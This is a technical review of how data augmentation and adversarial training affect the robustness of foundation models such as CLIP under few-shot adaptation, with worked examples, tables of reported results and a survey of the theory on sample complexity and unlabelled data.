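# Data augmentation and adversarial training for few-shot robustness of foundation models: what they can and cannot do

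## What few-shot adaptation is, and how augmentation and adversarial training work

Data augmentation and adversarial training are ways to make a machine-learning model less fragile by changing the data it trains on. Data augmentation adds altered or generated copies of the training examples to the training set, such as a photograph cropped differently or a sentence with a word swapped. Adversarial training uses inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a set limit, to make the current model fail. Researchers developed both methods on models that learned a single task from a large labelled dataset, such as ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

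Many projects now start with a foundation model, which someone else has pretrained on broad data, and adapt it to their task. In few-shot adaptation, the developer does this with about 1 to 16 labelled examples per class, usually because labels are expensive or the thing to be classified is rare. The adapted model may still have to handle images from a new hospital's scanner, or inputs designed to fool it. Augmentation and adversarial training are the standard tools for handling such inputs, but they were developed with far more data.

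### Adapting a pretrained model

Most few-shot research on images uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that matches images with text. It has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of captioned images pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. After that CLIP can classify zero-shot, meaning with no labelled examples from the task. The user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog"), and the model picks the class whose caption vector $t_k$ makes the smallest angle with the image vector $f(x)$:

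$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x), t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f(x), t_j)/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$, usually 0.01, turns small differences in angle into large differences in probability.

Few-shot adaptation starts from this and adds $m$ labelled images for each of $K$ classes. Training adjusts part of the system to lower the average cross-entropy loss over these $mK$ images, where the loss for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is $-\log p_y(x)$. The methods differ in which part they adjust.

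A linear classifier leaves the backbone (the pretrained network) unchanged and learns one weight vector per class on top of its output features. Full fine-tuning also changes every weight in the image encoder, and sometimes the text encoder. Partial fine-tuning changes only the last few blocks. A block is the group of layers that a transformer repeats, and the mid-sized CLIP has twelve of them.

Parameter-efficient tuning keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones. In prompt tuning, the new weights are vectors that replace the handwritten words before the class name, so the caption for class $k$ becomes $(v_1, \dots, v_M, [\text{class}_k])$. These vectors need not correspond to real words. An adapter is a small network added between existing layers. It computes $h = x + U\sigma(Dx)$, where $D$ reduces $x$ from $d$ dimensions to $r$, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function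 and $U$ expands the result back to $d$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) represents the change to a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two thin matrices. The layer then computes $h = Wx + \gamma BAx$, where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the developer can fold $BA$ into $W$ so that the model runs as fast as before. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) applies LoRA to few-shot CLIP with $r = 2$, on the query, key and value attention matrices in both encoders.

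The table shows how many parameters each method trains when adapting the mid-sized CLIP (ViT-B/16) to ImageNet with 16 images per class, or 16,000 images in all. These counts follow from the network's dimensions. The image encoder is 768 wide, the text encoder is 512 wide, and each has twelve blocks. For the adapters, *AdapterTune* (2026) gives the formula $2rd + r + d$ per block.

| Method | Trainable numbers | Per labelled image |
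|---|---|---|
| Text prompt, 16 vectors | 8,192 | 0.5 |
| LoRA, rank 2, both encoders | 184,320 | 12 |
| Adapters, rank 16, image encoder only | 304,320 | 19 |
| Linear classifier | 512,000 | 32 |
| Last four blocks of the image encoder | about 28 million | about 1,800 |
| Whole image encoder | about 86 million | about 5,400 |

Adapters and fine-tuning are usually combined with a linear classifier, which adds about half a million weights. On a ten-class task the classifier has only 5,120 weights, but the encoder stays the same size, so fine-tuning adjusts 86 million weights using 160 images.

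Few-shot adaptation can overfit. With thousands of adjustable numbers per image, training can fit the images in many ways, including by relying on a background or camera angle that a few of them happen to share. *Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model With Adaptive Focal Loss* (2026) reported something similar in screening for mild cognitive impairment, a possible early stage of dementia. It compared three prompt vectors, 1,152 numbers in total, with two LoRA versions that trained tens of thousands more. Prompt tuning detected more of the true cases, and the larger LoRA had the least stable accuracy of all the configurations.

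But the parameter count predicts less than one might expect. *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and Kong, 2025) compared the main methods on 16-shot ImageNet. It measured clean accuracy (on unaltered test images from the training distribution) and average accuracy on four test sets with a natural shift, such as sketches.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under natural shift |
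|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.75% | 57.15% |
| Text prompt (CoOp) | 71.69% | 59.24% |
| Linear classifier | 73.74% | 60.29% |
| Full fine-tuning | 72.81% | 61.29% |
| Last four blocks | 74.29% | 61.21% |

Full fine-tuning remained competitive and was marginally the best of these methods on the shifted images. The settings explain part of this. Wang and colleagues gave the backbone a learning rate a thousand times smaller than the classifier's, and they used a validation set to choose the settings and stopping point. They acknowledge that real users often have no large validation set, so the result depends somewhat on having one.

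Methods that train few parameters can overfit too. In *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP for 300 epochs (passes through the data), ten times their normal schedule. Averaged over 11 datasets, LoRA's test accuracy ended 7.97 points below its peak. In another experiment, they trained on half of the classes, with 16 images per class. LoRA scored 87.1% on those classes but 35.0% on the other half, where CLIP scores 64.1% without adaptation. Mrabah and colleagues were promoting their own optimiser and did not tune the rival methods to each dataset, so the gaps may overstate its advantage. Still, training a few hundred thousand parameters was clearly enough to reduce CLIP's accuracy on the classes left out of training.

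They also compared the gradient from one image per class with the gradient from 16 images per class. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss fastest. On satellite images, the two gradients agreed in sign on only about 58% of the weights, where chance would give 50%, and the sizes of the changes could differ by orders of magnitude. Any method that trains on a handful of images has to deal with this noise, however it alters the images first.

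The location of the trainable parameters matters as well as their number. The gradient has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach a prompt at the input, while LoRA has parameters to update at each layer along the way. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) calls the prompt the weaker lever for this reason, though it has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters. Fewer parameters don't necessarily make training faster. Zanella and Ben Ayed report that training on 16-shot ImageNet takes two hours with prompt tuning and 50 minutes with LoRA.

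### Natural shift, corruption and attack

"Robust" can mean three quite different things in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they measured.

Under natural shift, the test inputs are real and unmodified but come from a different source than the training data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered them to test the model. ImageNet has several companion test sets for natural shift. ImageNet-V2 was newly collected under a similar protocol, ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches per class, and ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons. ImageNet-A contains only real photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified, so its images are natural but adversarially selected. Accuracy on a test set from a different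 distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

Corruption means noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage, which a program applies at random and at a chosen strength. The corruption score is an average over this damage. An attack searches for the worst input within a limit, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the model still gets right after a stated attack within a stated limit. A model can therefore have a high corruption score and low robust accuracy.

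CLIP, the clearest example, handles natural shift fairly well for a model with no training on the task, but it has almost no resistance to adversarial attack. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that its ImageNet accuracy drops from 59.72% on clean images to 0.00% under an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average drop from 53.2% to 2.4% over eight other datasets. The 2.4% probably overstates CLIP's robustness, because nearly all of it comes from the aircraft dataset, where the clean and attacked scores are identical for every method listed. That looks more like an attack that never took effect than like resistance.

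Training models against attacks does not also make them robust to natural changes in images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on attacked images. These averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below standard CLIP. An earlier study by Taori and colleagues was broader, though it predates CLIP. Across 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, they found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural robustness. As a partial exception, adversarially trained networks were more robust to changes between neighbouring video frames than their clean accuracy predicted, but on the hardest frames they were still less accurate, on average, than the same networks with ordinary training.

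Gains can fail to transfer even from one kind of corruption to another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks trained on blurred images improved on new blurred images, and stronger blur in training helped more. Their performance on other families of corruption did not change.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) sets out a guarantee for plain random noise. If the smallest change that flips a prediction has length $r$, no noise shorter than $r$ can flip it, so increasing $r$ must help against noise. The guarantee doesn't cover fog or a switch from photograph to sketch, which change an image by far more than any $r$ that adversarial training achieves, and in a structured direction. A new guarantee for fog would need a good mathematical description of all the foggy versions of a picture, and nobody has one. In *Stylized Adversarial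 Defense* (2020), a normally trained network beat two adversarially trained ones on common corruptions. The paper's own adversarial method beat all three, so adversarial training doesn't always make a network worse on corruptions.

### Standard augmentation

Augmentation replaces each training example $x$ with a randomly transformed copy $T(x)$ and keeps the label. Training then minimises the average loss over examples and over transformations:

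$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{T} \big[ L(f_\theta(T(x)), y) \big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trainable numbers and $f_\theta$ for the whole classifier. The basic augmentation for images is to take a random crop, resize it to the full frame, and mirror it half of the time. Many few-shot studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, use only these steps. RandAugment adds variety. For each image, it draws a few operations from a fixed list, such as rotation, shear, and changes to contrast, colour or brightness, and applies them all at the same strength. The developer has to choose only the number of operations and their strength.

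Mixup blends two training examples and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. No such animal exists. The purpose is to make the model's output change smoothly between examples instead of jumping somewhere in the gap.

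Text is harder to augment, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Word replacement swaps some words for synonyms, taken from a dictionary or suggested by a language model. Back-translation translates the sentence into another language and back, which tends to change the wording but keep the meaning. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses back-translation as one of the text corruptions for testing models. When a developer augments with the same operation that the benchmark later applies, a good score shows little more than that the model handles that operation.

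### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training swaps the average over transformations for a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss, with no coordinate moving by more than $\epsilon$. For an image with values between 0 and 1, a typical limit is $\epsilon = 4/255$, a change most people would not notice. The outer problem is to adjust the model so that its loss on these worst cases is low. The worst cases change as the model changes, so training repeats the search for every batch of examples.

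For a deep network no formula gives the inner maximum. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by taking small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big( x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big) \Big)$$

PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input while keeping the model's weights fixed. The gradient's sign at each pixel value shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss, and PGD moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. If a value ends up more than $\epsilon$ from its original, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to exactly $\epsilon$ away. For images, each value is also kept between 0 and 1. Ten such steps are common, and each needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

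In few-shot work, the outer minimization often updates far fewer parameters than the whole network has. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) search for the worst pixel changes within $\epsilon$ as usual, but update only the prompts and a small projection that links them, leaving CLIP frozen. Wang and colleagues alter the model's internal features instead of the image's pixels, which takes less compute. Ten epochs of partial fine-tuning took them 1.0 hour with the attack and 0.4 hours without it. They aimed for accuracy under natural shift. A limit on feature changes doesn't correspond to any particular limit on pixel changes, so this training doesn't by itself guarantee robustness to someone who alters the image.

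### A worked example

A linear classifier with two inputs can illustrate how random changes and attacks differ. Its weights are $w = (2, -1)$, so it predicts $+1$ when the score $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive. The input $(0.3, 0.2)$ has label $+1$ and a score of $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, so the classifier gets it right. Now suppose each coordinate can move by up to 0.2.

An attacker lowers the score by reducing $x_1$, which has a positive weight, and raising $x_2$, which has a negative one. Each unit of movement lowers the score by the size of that feature's weight, so the largest possible drop is $0.2 \times (2 + 1) = 0.6$. The score then falls to $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

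PGD arrives at the same point. With any standard loss, the sign of the gradient is $(-1, +1)$. A step of size $\alpha = 0.12$ leads to $(0.18, 0.32)$, where the score is 0.04 and the answer is still barely correct. A second step leads to $(0.06, 0.44)$, but each coordinate is then 0.24 from its starting value, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. The projection moves the point back to $(0.1, 0.4)$, where the score is $-0.2$.

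Compare that with the four corner changes, which move each coordinate by the full 0.2 one way or the other:

| Change | New input | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.2, +0.2) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.6 | correct |
| (+0.2, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.0) | 1.0 | correct |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | (0.1, 0.0) | 0.2 | correct |
| (−0.2, +0.2) | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 | wrong |

A developer who augments with a randomly chosen corner of the square finds the error one time in four. Drawing changes evenly from the whole square lowers the chance to one in sixteen, but a few dozen random copies would still be enough to find the error in this example.

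Random copies become less likely to come close to the attack as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a linear classifier has $d$ inputs with weights of equal size $c$. An attacker who changes each input by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon c d$, because the attacker can choose every change to push the score the same way. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only $\epsilon c \sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the attack is about 388 times stronger than a typical random change of the same size per pixel, and no realistic number of random copies would come close to it. Deep networks are not linear, but the gap between the effects of random noise and PGD on CLIP suggests that the same thing happens in them.

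The input in this example has a score of 0.4, but it needs a score above 0.6 to stay correctly classified under every permitted change. Adversarial training can raise the score or shrink the weights on input features that help the attacker more than they help the prediction. Identifying those features takes data, and in some mathematical models robustness requires many more examples than accuracy does.

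### What the methods assumed about their data

Augmentation and adversarial training both create variants of existing examples, and few-shot adaptation has far fewer distinct examples than large-data training. A hundred crops of one photograph of a heron teach the model that position and scale don't matter, but not what herons look like in flight, in fog, or at another age. The model knows that only if the backbone learned it in pretraining. An adversarially perturbed copy of the photograph has the same limit, because it shows the same heron with slightly different pixels.

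Both methods were also developed for networks in which every layer is trained. In adversarial training, this lets early layers learn to stop passing on small perturbations. Whether this is still possible depends on the adaptation method. Full fine-tuning allows it in principle, although a learning rate of one in a million keeps the backbone close to its pretrained weights. LoRA in the image encoder and prompts on the image side can change the image features to some extent. A linear classifier or a text prompt cannot change them at all. If an attack moves a dog's feature vector into the region where cats lie, training can then only move the boundary between the two classes, which may cause real cats to be misclassified. Sheng and colleagues make a similar point about tuning text prompts, which leaves the features of attacked images unchanged and far from the correct side of the boundary.

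Whether an altered input keeps its label depends on the task, not on the number of examples. A mirrored cat is still a cat, whether the training set has one cat or a thousand. But a mistake does more harm when there are few examples. If a crop cuts the bird out of a picture, the model trains on a branch labelled "bird". With a thousand photographs, the branches differ and the error mostly averages out, but with a single photograph the same branch keeps coming back. The developer also has few spare labelled images for detecting the damage. Someone can check altered images or sentences and discard the bad ones, which is quick with 16 examples per class, but nobody can check altered features this way.

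## What theory says about robustness from few examples

A handful of examples may contain too little information to make a classifier robust, even when every altered input keeps its correct label. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a simple classification problem, and later theorists asked where the missing information could come from. All of these proofs concern models much simpler than CLIP, so how far they apply to a real foundation model depends on which of their assumptions still hold.

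### One example for accuracy, more for robustness

The problem has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and inputs with $d$ coordinates. Each class forms a round cloud of points:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g$$

Here $y$ is the label, $g$ is independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate, and $\theta$ is the centre of the positive class. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has a signal of about 1. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as high as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d^{1/4}$ is about 20. The noise in any one coordinate can then be much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine weak evidence from thousands of coordinates.

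The learner averages $y_i x_i$ over its $n$ labelled examples to get a weight vector $w$, then predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single example is enough, with high probability, for a clean error of at most 1%. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, the same learner reaches 1% robust error once

$$n \ge \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \epsilon \le \tfrac{1}{4} d^{-1/4} \\ c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d} & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{4} d^{-1/4} \le \epsilon \le \tfrac{1}{4} \end{cases}$$

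They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With $n \le c'\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any algorithm is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/d)$, roughly the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The common summary of this result, one example for accuracy and $\sqrt{d}$ for robustness, is right for an attack of fixed size, up to the logarithm and some unspecified constants. Against a weak enough attacker, one example is enough for both.

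The square root comes from noise in the learned weights. With $n$ examples, $w$ equals $\theta$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. On a new clean input, that noise mostly cancels, and the score averages $\theta \cdot \theta = d$. As in the earlier linear example, an attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. When noise dominates the weights, the reduction is roughly $\epsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack therefore reduces the average score to zero or below unless $n$ is larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, and $\sigma^2$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

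The proof of the result about all algorithms depends on how much can be learned about $\theta$ from the examples. The best estimate of $\theta$ from $n$ noisy examples has coordinates of typical size $\sqrt{n}/\sigma$. If $\epsilon$ is larger than every one of them, the attacker can subtract the entire estimate from a positive input, or add it to a negative one. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those $n$ examples. (The logarithm appears because the largest of $d$ random coordinates is somewhat bigger than a typical one.) The attack makes the same change to every input in a class, so the bound also covers an adversary who can only shift the class centres, which is a worst-case form of distribution shift.

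The table gives the approximate robust accuracy of the averaging classifier for $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}d^{1/4}$ and $\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{4}$. These constants are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Clean accuracy is above 99.9% even with one example.

| Labelled examples in total | $d$ = 3,072 (32 × 32 image) | $d$ = 150,528 (224 × 224 image) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 80% | under 0.1% |
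| 4 | over 99.9% | about 50% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Between the two image sizes, $\sqrt{d}$ grows sevenfold, but the lower bound grows only 4.7-fold because of its logarithmic factor. One example is far too few at the larger size, but with these constants 16 are more than enough at both. The proof therefore shows how the number of examples needed grows with $d$, but not that 16 are too few. In real photographs, unlike in the model, neighbouring pixels are nearly the same, so a larger picture doesn't add independent noise the way a larger $d$ does.

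Foundation models break a more basic assumption. The lower bound assumes that $\theta$ is drawn at random and that the learner starts with no information about where the classes lie, whereas a pretrained model starts with much relevant knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues suggest prior information as a way around the bound and analyze a case where it works. If every clean coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, rounding each coordinate to the nearer value before classifying undoes any attack with $\epsilon < 1$. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too, while a linear classifier without the rounding still needs many.

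A rounding layer also let networks reach good robust accuracy with far fewer training images on real handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the layer made no significant difference. Prior knowledge can therefore remove the need for more examples, but only if it can be used to defeat the particular attack.

### Unlabelled data and pretraining

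Robustness largely means that predictions don't change when the input changes slightly, and checking this requires no labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise by splitting the expected robust error into a stability part and an accuracy part, with only the latter involving labels.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that unlabelled data can make up for a shortage of labelled examples in the two-cloud model. In their method, self-training, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples guesses labels for a large unlabelled pool, and a second classifier trains on those guesses. Suppose the guesses are right two times in three. Averaging the inputs multiplied by their guessed labels gives about $\tfrac{2}{3}\theta - \tfrac{1}{3}\theta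 = \tfrac{1}{3}\theta$, plus noise that shrinks as the pool grows. This average is shorter than $\theta$ but points in nearly the same direction, and only the direction affects the prediction. The full proof also handles guesses that correlate with the noise. It requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as fully supervised learning would need labelled ones, a factor that doesn't grow with $d$.

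Irrelevant data increases the amount of data needed, though. If only a share $\alpha$ of the pool comes from the task, the number of relevant inputs required grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the whole pool has to grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. If one image in a hundred is relevant, the pool needs 10,000 times as many images.

On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones. Robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 8/255$ rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. With only 8,000 labels and the unlabelled images, their method still beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. On photographs of house numbers, removing the labels from the extra images lowered accuracy by less than one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports similar results with 4,000 labels, where unlabelled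 images gave over 95% of the gain that labelled ones would have. But 4,000 labels across ten classes is still 400 per class, far more than in few-shot adaptation.

Standard augmentation did not substitute for new inputs in these experiments. Carmon and colleagues added Cutout and AutoAugment to robust training on the labelled images alone and found essentially no improvement, although both schemes considerably improve clean accuracy in ordinary training.

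In the two-cloud model, pretraining on a huge number of inputs would replace the unlabelled pool, because anything that reveals the direction of $\theta$ makes the classifier both more accurate and more robust. Real networks, however, can become accurate without becoming robust. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 images for self-training with an ordinary loss, clean accuracy reached 96.4% and robust accuracy was 0%. CLIP fits the same pattern, failing almost completely under attack after training on hundreds of millions of images.

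They also list a CIFAR-10 model by other researchers that was adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy under attack was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for an earlier adversarially trained model without that pretraining. An attack with 1,000 restarts later lowered the pretrained model's accuracy to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set. The training objective seems to matter at least as much as the number of images.

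### Adversarial pretraining and in-context learning

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, offers a mathematical explanation for that difference. The paper studies in-context learning, where a transformer receives a few labelled demonstrations in its input and classifies a new query without changing its weights. Each task again consists of two Gaussian clouds, but now the features (the directions in which inputs vary) can differ in both signal and noise. The tasks share one set of signal strengths $\mu_i$ and, in the simplest case, one set of variances $\lambda_i$, but each task rotates the features into its own random directions. The attacker can alter the query by a limited total length but does not alter the demonstrations.

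The best robust classifier in this setting gives feature $i$ the weight

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's strength. Take one feature with signal 1 and variance 1, and another with signal 0.1 and variance 0.01. Each signal equals one standard deviation, so the two features are equally informative on clean data. An ordinary classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, and its average score is $1 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.1 = 2$. An attacker who moves the second feature by just 0.2 cancels that score completely. With $\tau = 1$ the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The average score is then 0.51, and the same move costs only 0.02.

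If all the variances are equal, $\tau$ shrinks every weight by the same factor and the direction stays the same, so ordinary training already gives the best robust classifier. Schmidt and Carmon's model has equal variances, which helps explain why clean data was enough there (though they limit the attacker's change to each coordinate, not its total length). With unequal variances, Kumano proves that ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap to the best possible robust error, even with infinitely many tasks and demonstrations. Adversarial pretraining closes the gap in a deep enough network. With $T$ pretraining tasks and $N$ demonstrations, the excess error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$.

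This result is encouraging because the compute-heavy adversarial training happens once and later users need only clean demonstrations. An earlier paper by Kumano and colleagues had a similar result, but Kumano describes it as covering only a single layer with features of just two strengths, and as bounding an average margin instead of robust accuracy.

The theory is less encouraging about few-shot use. Ordinary prediction needs one demonstration to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ to come equally close, where $d$ is the input dimension. Adversarial pretraining teaches the model which kinds of feature to rely on, but the model still has to find the new task's directions from the demonstrations. Kumano's main simulation used 100,000 demonstrations per task in only 100 dimensions.

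Another test used six-layer transformers on two-class tasks with real images from classes that never appeared in pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

Real foundation models violate several of the theory's assumptions. Their tasks don't share one set of signals and variances, and the theory uses linear attention instead of the usual mechanism. Most importantly, CLIP's pretraining was not adversarial, so the positive theorem doesn't apply to it. Kumano discloses that generative AI supplied critical ingredients for the proofs and reports checking all of them independently.

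The assumption of clean demonstrations matters when an outsider can write part of the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies attacks on the demonstrations in linear regression tasks. Adversarial training made eight-layer transformers more robust, to a degree the paper calls surprising given how hard robust regression is. Longer contexts could help when the number of corrupted tokens stayed fixed, but not when their proportion stayed fixed. This is a problem for a prompt with 16 examples, where one corrupted example makes up 6% of the data.

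### How correctly labelled data can raise the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding data can make a classifier worse, even when every added label is correct. The paper studies linear regression without noise, in which many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly and training picks the shortest.

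A small case shows how this happens. It starts from pretrained weights and makes the smallest change that fits the new data. This version is an illustration, since Raghunathan and colleagues start from zero, but moving the origin leaves the algebra the same. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and variances 10 and 1, and its pretrained weights fall short of the correct ones by $(0, 2)$. Its mean squared error is

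$$10 \times 0^2 + 1 \times 2^2 = 4$$

Now add the training point $(1, 1)$ with its correct output. The model's prediction there is 2 too low, and the smallest weight change that raises it by 2 is $(1, 1)$. This repairs half of the error in the second weight, but it also moves the first weight, which was already right, by 1. The new error is

$$10 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 1^2 = 11$$

The model now fits the added point perfectly but is nearly three times worse on average. One point isn't enough to determine which of the two weights was wrong, so training splits the correction evenly between them, and half of it changes the weight on the input where mistakes add the most to the average error.

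Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula. If $v$ is the change in the weights, $w$ the shortfall that remains and $\Sigma$ the matrix of input variances and covariances, the error falls by

$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2 w^\top \Sigma v$$

The first term is the benefit of fitting the new point and is never negative, but the second can be. Here the terms are 11 and −18, which add up to a reduction of −7, so the error rises from 4 to 11. The paper also gives conditions under which added data is always safe, and the same example can illustrate each of them.

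| Added data | Input variances | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10 and 1 | 4 | 11 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 10 and 1 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 10 and 1 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, errors count equally in every direction. In the third, the added point lies along one of the directions in which the inputs vary independently. In the last, the data covers every direction and so fully determines the solution. Few-shot adaptation is far from this last condition. Even a hundred crops of each of 160 photographs leave most directions in a space of 86 million weights undetermined, and the optimiser's rule determines how the weights change in those directions.

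Unlabelled inputs help here too, because they show which mistakes add most to the error. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training, the method Carmon's group used, never raises clean error in this regression setting if the unlabelled pool is infinite. In the example, it would fit $(1, 1)$ with the change that alters typical predictions least, which is about $(0.18, 1.82)$, and the error would drop to 0.36. For a developer with few labels but plenty of unlabelled images from the task, this is probably the most useful positive result in the theory.

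Their CIFAR-10 experiments agree with the account. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy most when the training set was small, and the reduction shrank as labelled data grew. On the full training set, adding robust self-training to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Extra altered data was not always harmful, since training on random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.1%, and accuracy under the worst rotation or shift from 0.2% to 67.7%.

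Others think a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a setting where the trade-off provably exists, and Kumano finds one that persists with infinite data. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can even widen the gap in clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that people easily classify slightly altered photographs, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. That seems right for small pixel changes to clear photographs, but less obvious for ambiguous inputs, where a small change can affect how likely each label is to be correct. With 16 examples per class, the dispute hardly matters, because data is scarce whichever side is right.

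The effect could be weaker in real adaptation than in the regression model because developers stop training early and use small learning rates, so the foundation model doesn't have to fit every augmented copy exactly. It could also be stronger, because the labels and the model's form are less perfect than the theory assumes. The example shows that harm is possible, but it can't be used to predict how often harm will occur.

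### Diverse augmentation and closeness to the test data

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) claim to prove that more diverse augmented images improve robustness, in the introduction to *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*. They train a small student network to imitate a teacher, CLIP. To create the augmented images, they search for small image changes that increase the teacher's error and pass the results through an image generator, which turns pixel noise into more natural-looking variation. They keep only the images that the teacher still classifies correctly and train the student to match the teacher's outputs on them.

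The central inequality bounds the error on a test distribution $P'$ after training on $n$ examples from $P$:

$$\text{error on } P' \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{distance}(P', P) + \xi(n)$$

The last term covers overfitting and shrinks as $n$ grows. Augmentation that moves the training distribution closer to the test distribution lowers the bound by reducing the distance between them. Diverse augmentation that moves the data somewhere else doesn't have this benefit. A developer who expects sketches should therefore add sketch-like images, but the bound gives little guidance when the coming shift is unknown.

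This does not prove that diverse augmentation helps, because lowering the upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily lower the error. A second inequality in the paper limits the size of the difference between two augmentation schemes but doesn't show which is better. Zhou and colleagues themselves write that a more diverse source "potentially results in greater variations in performance".

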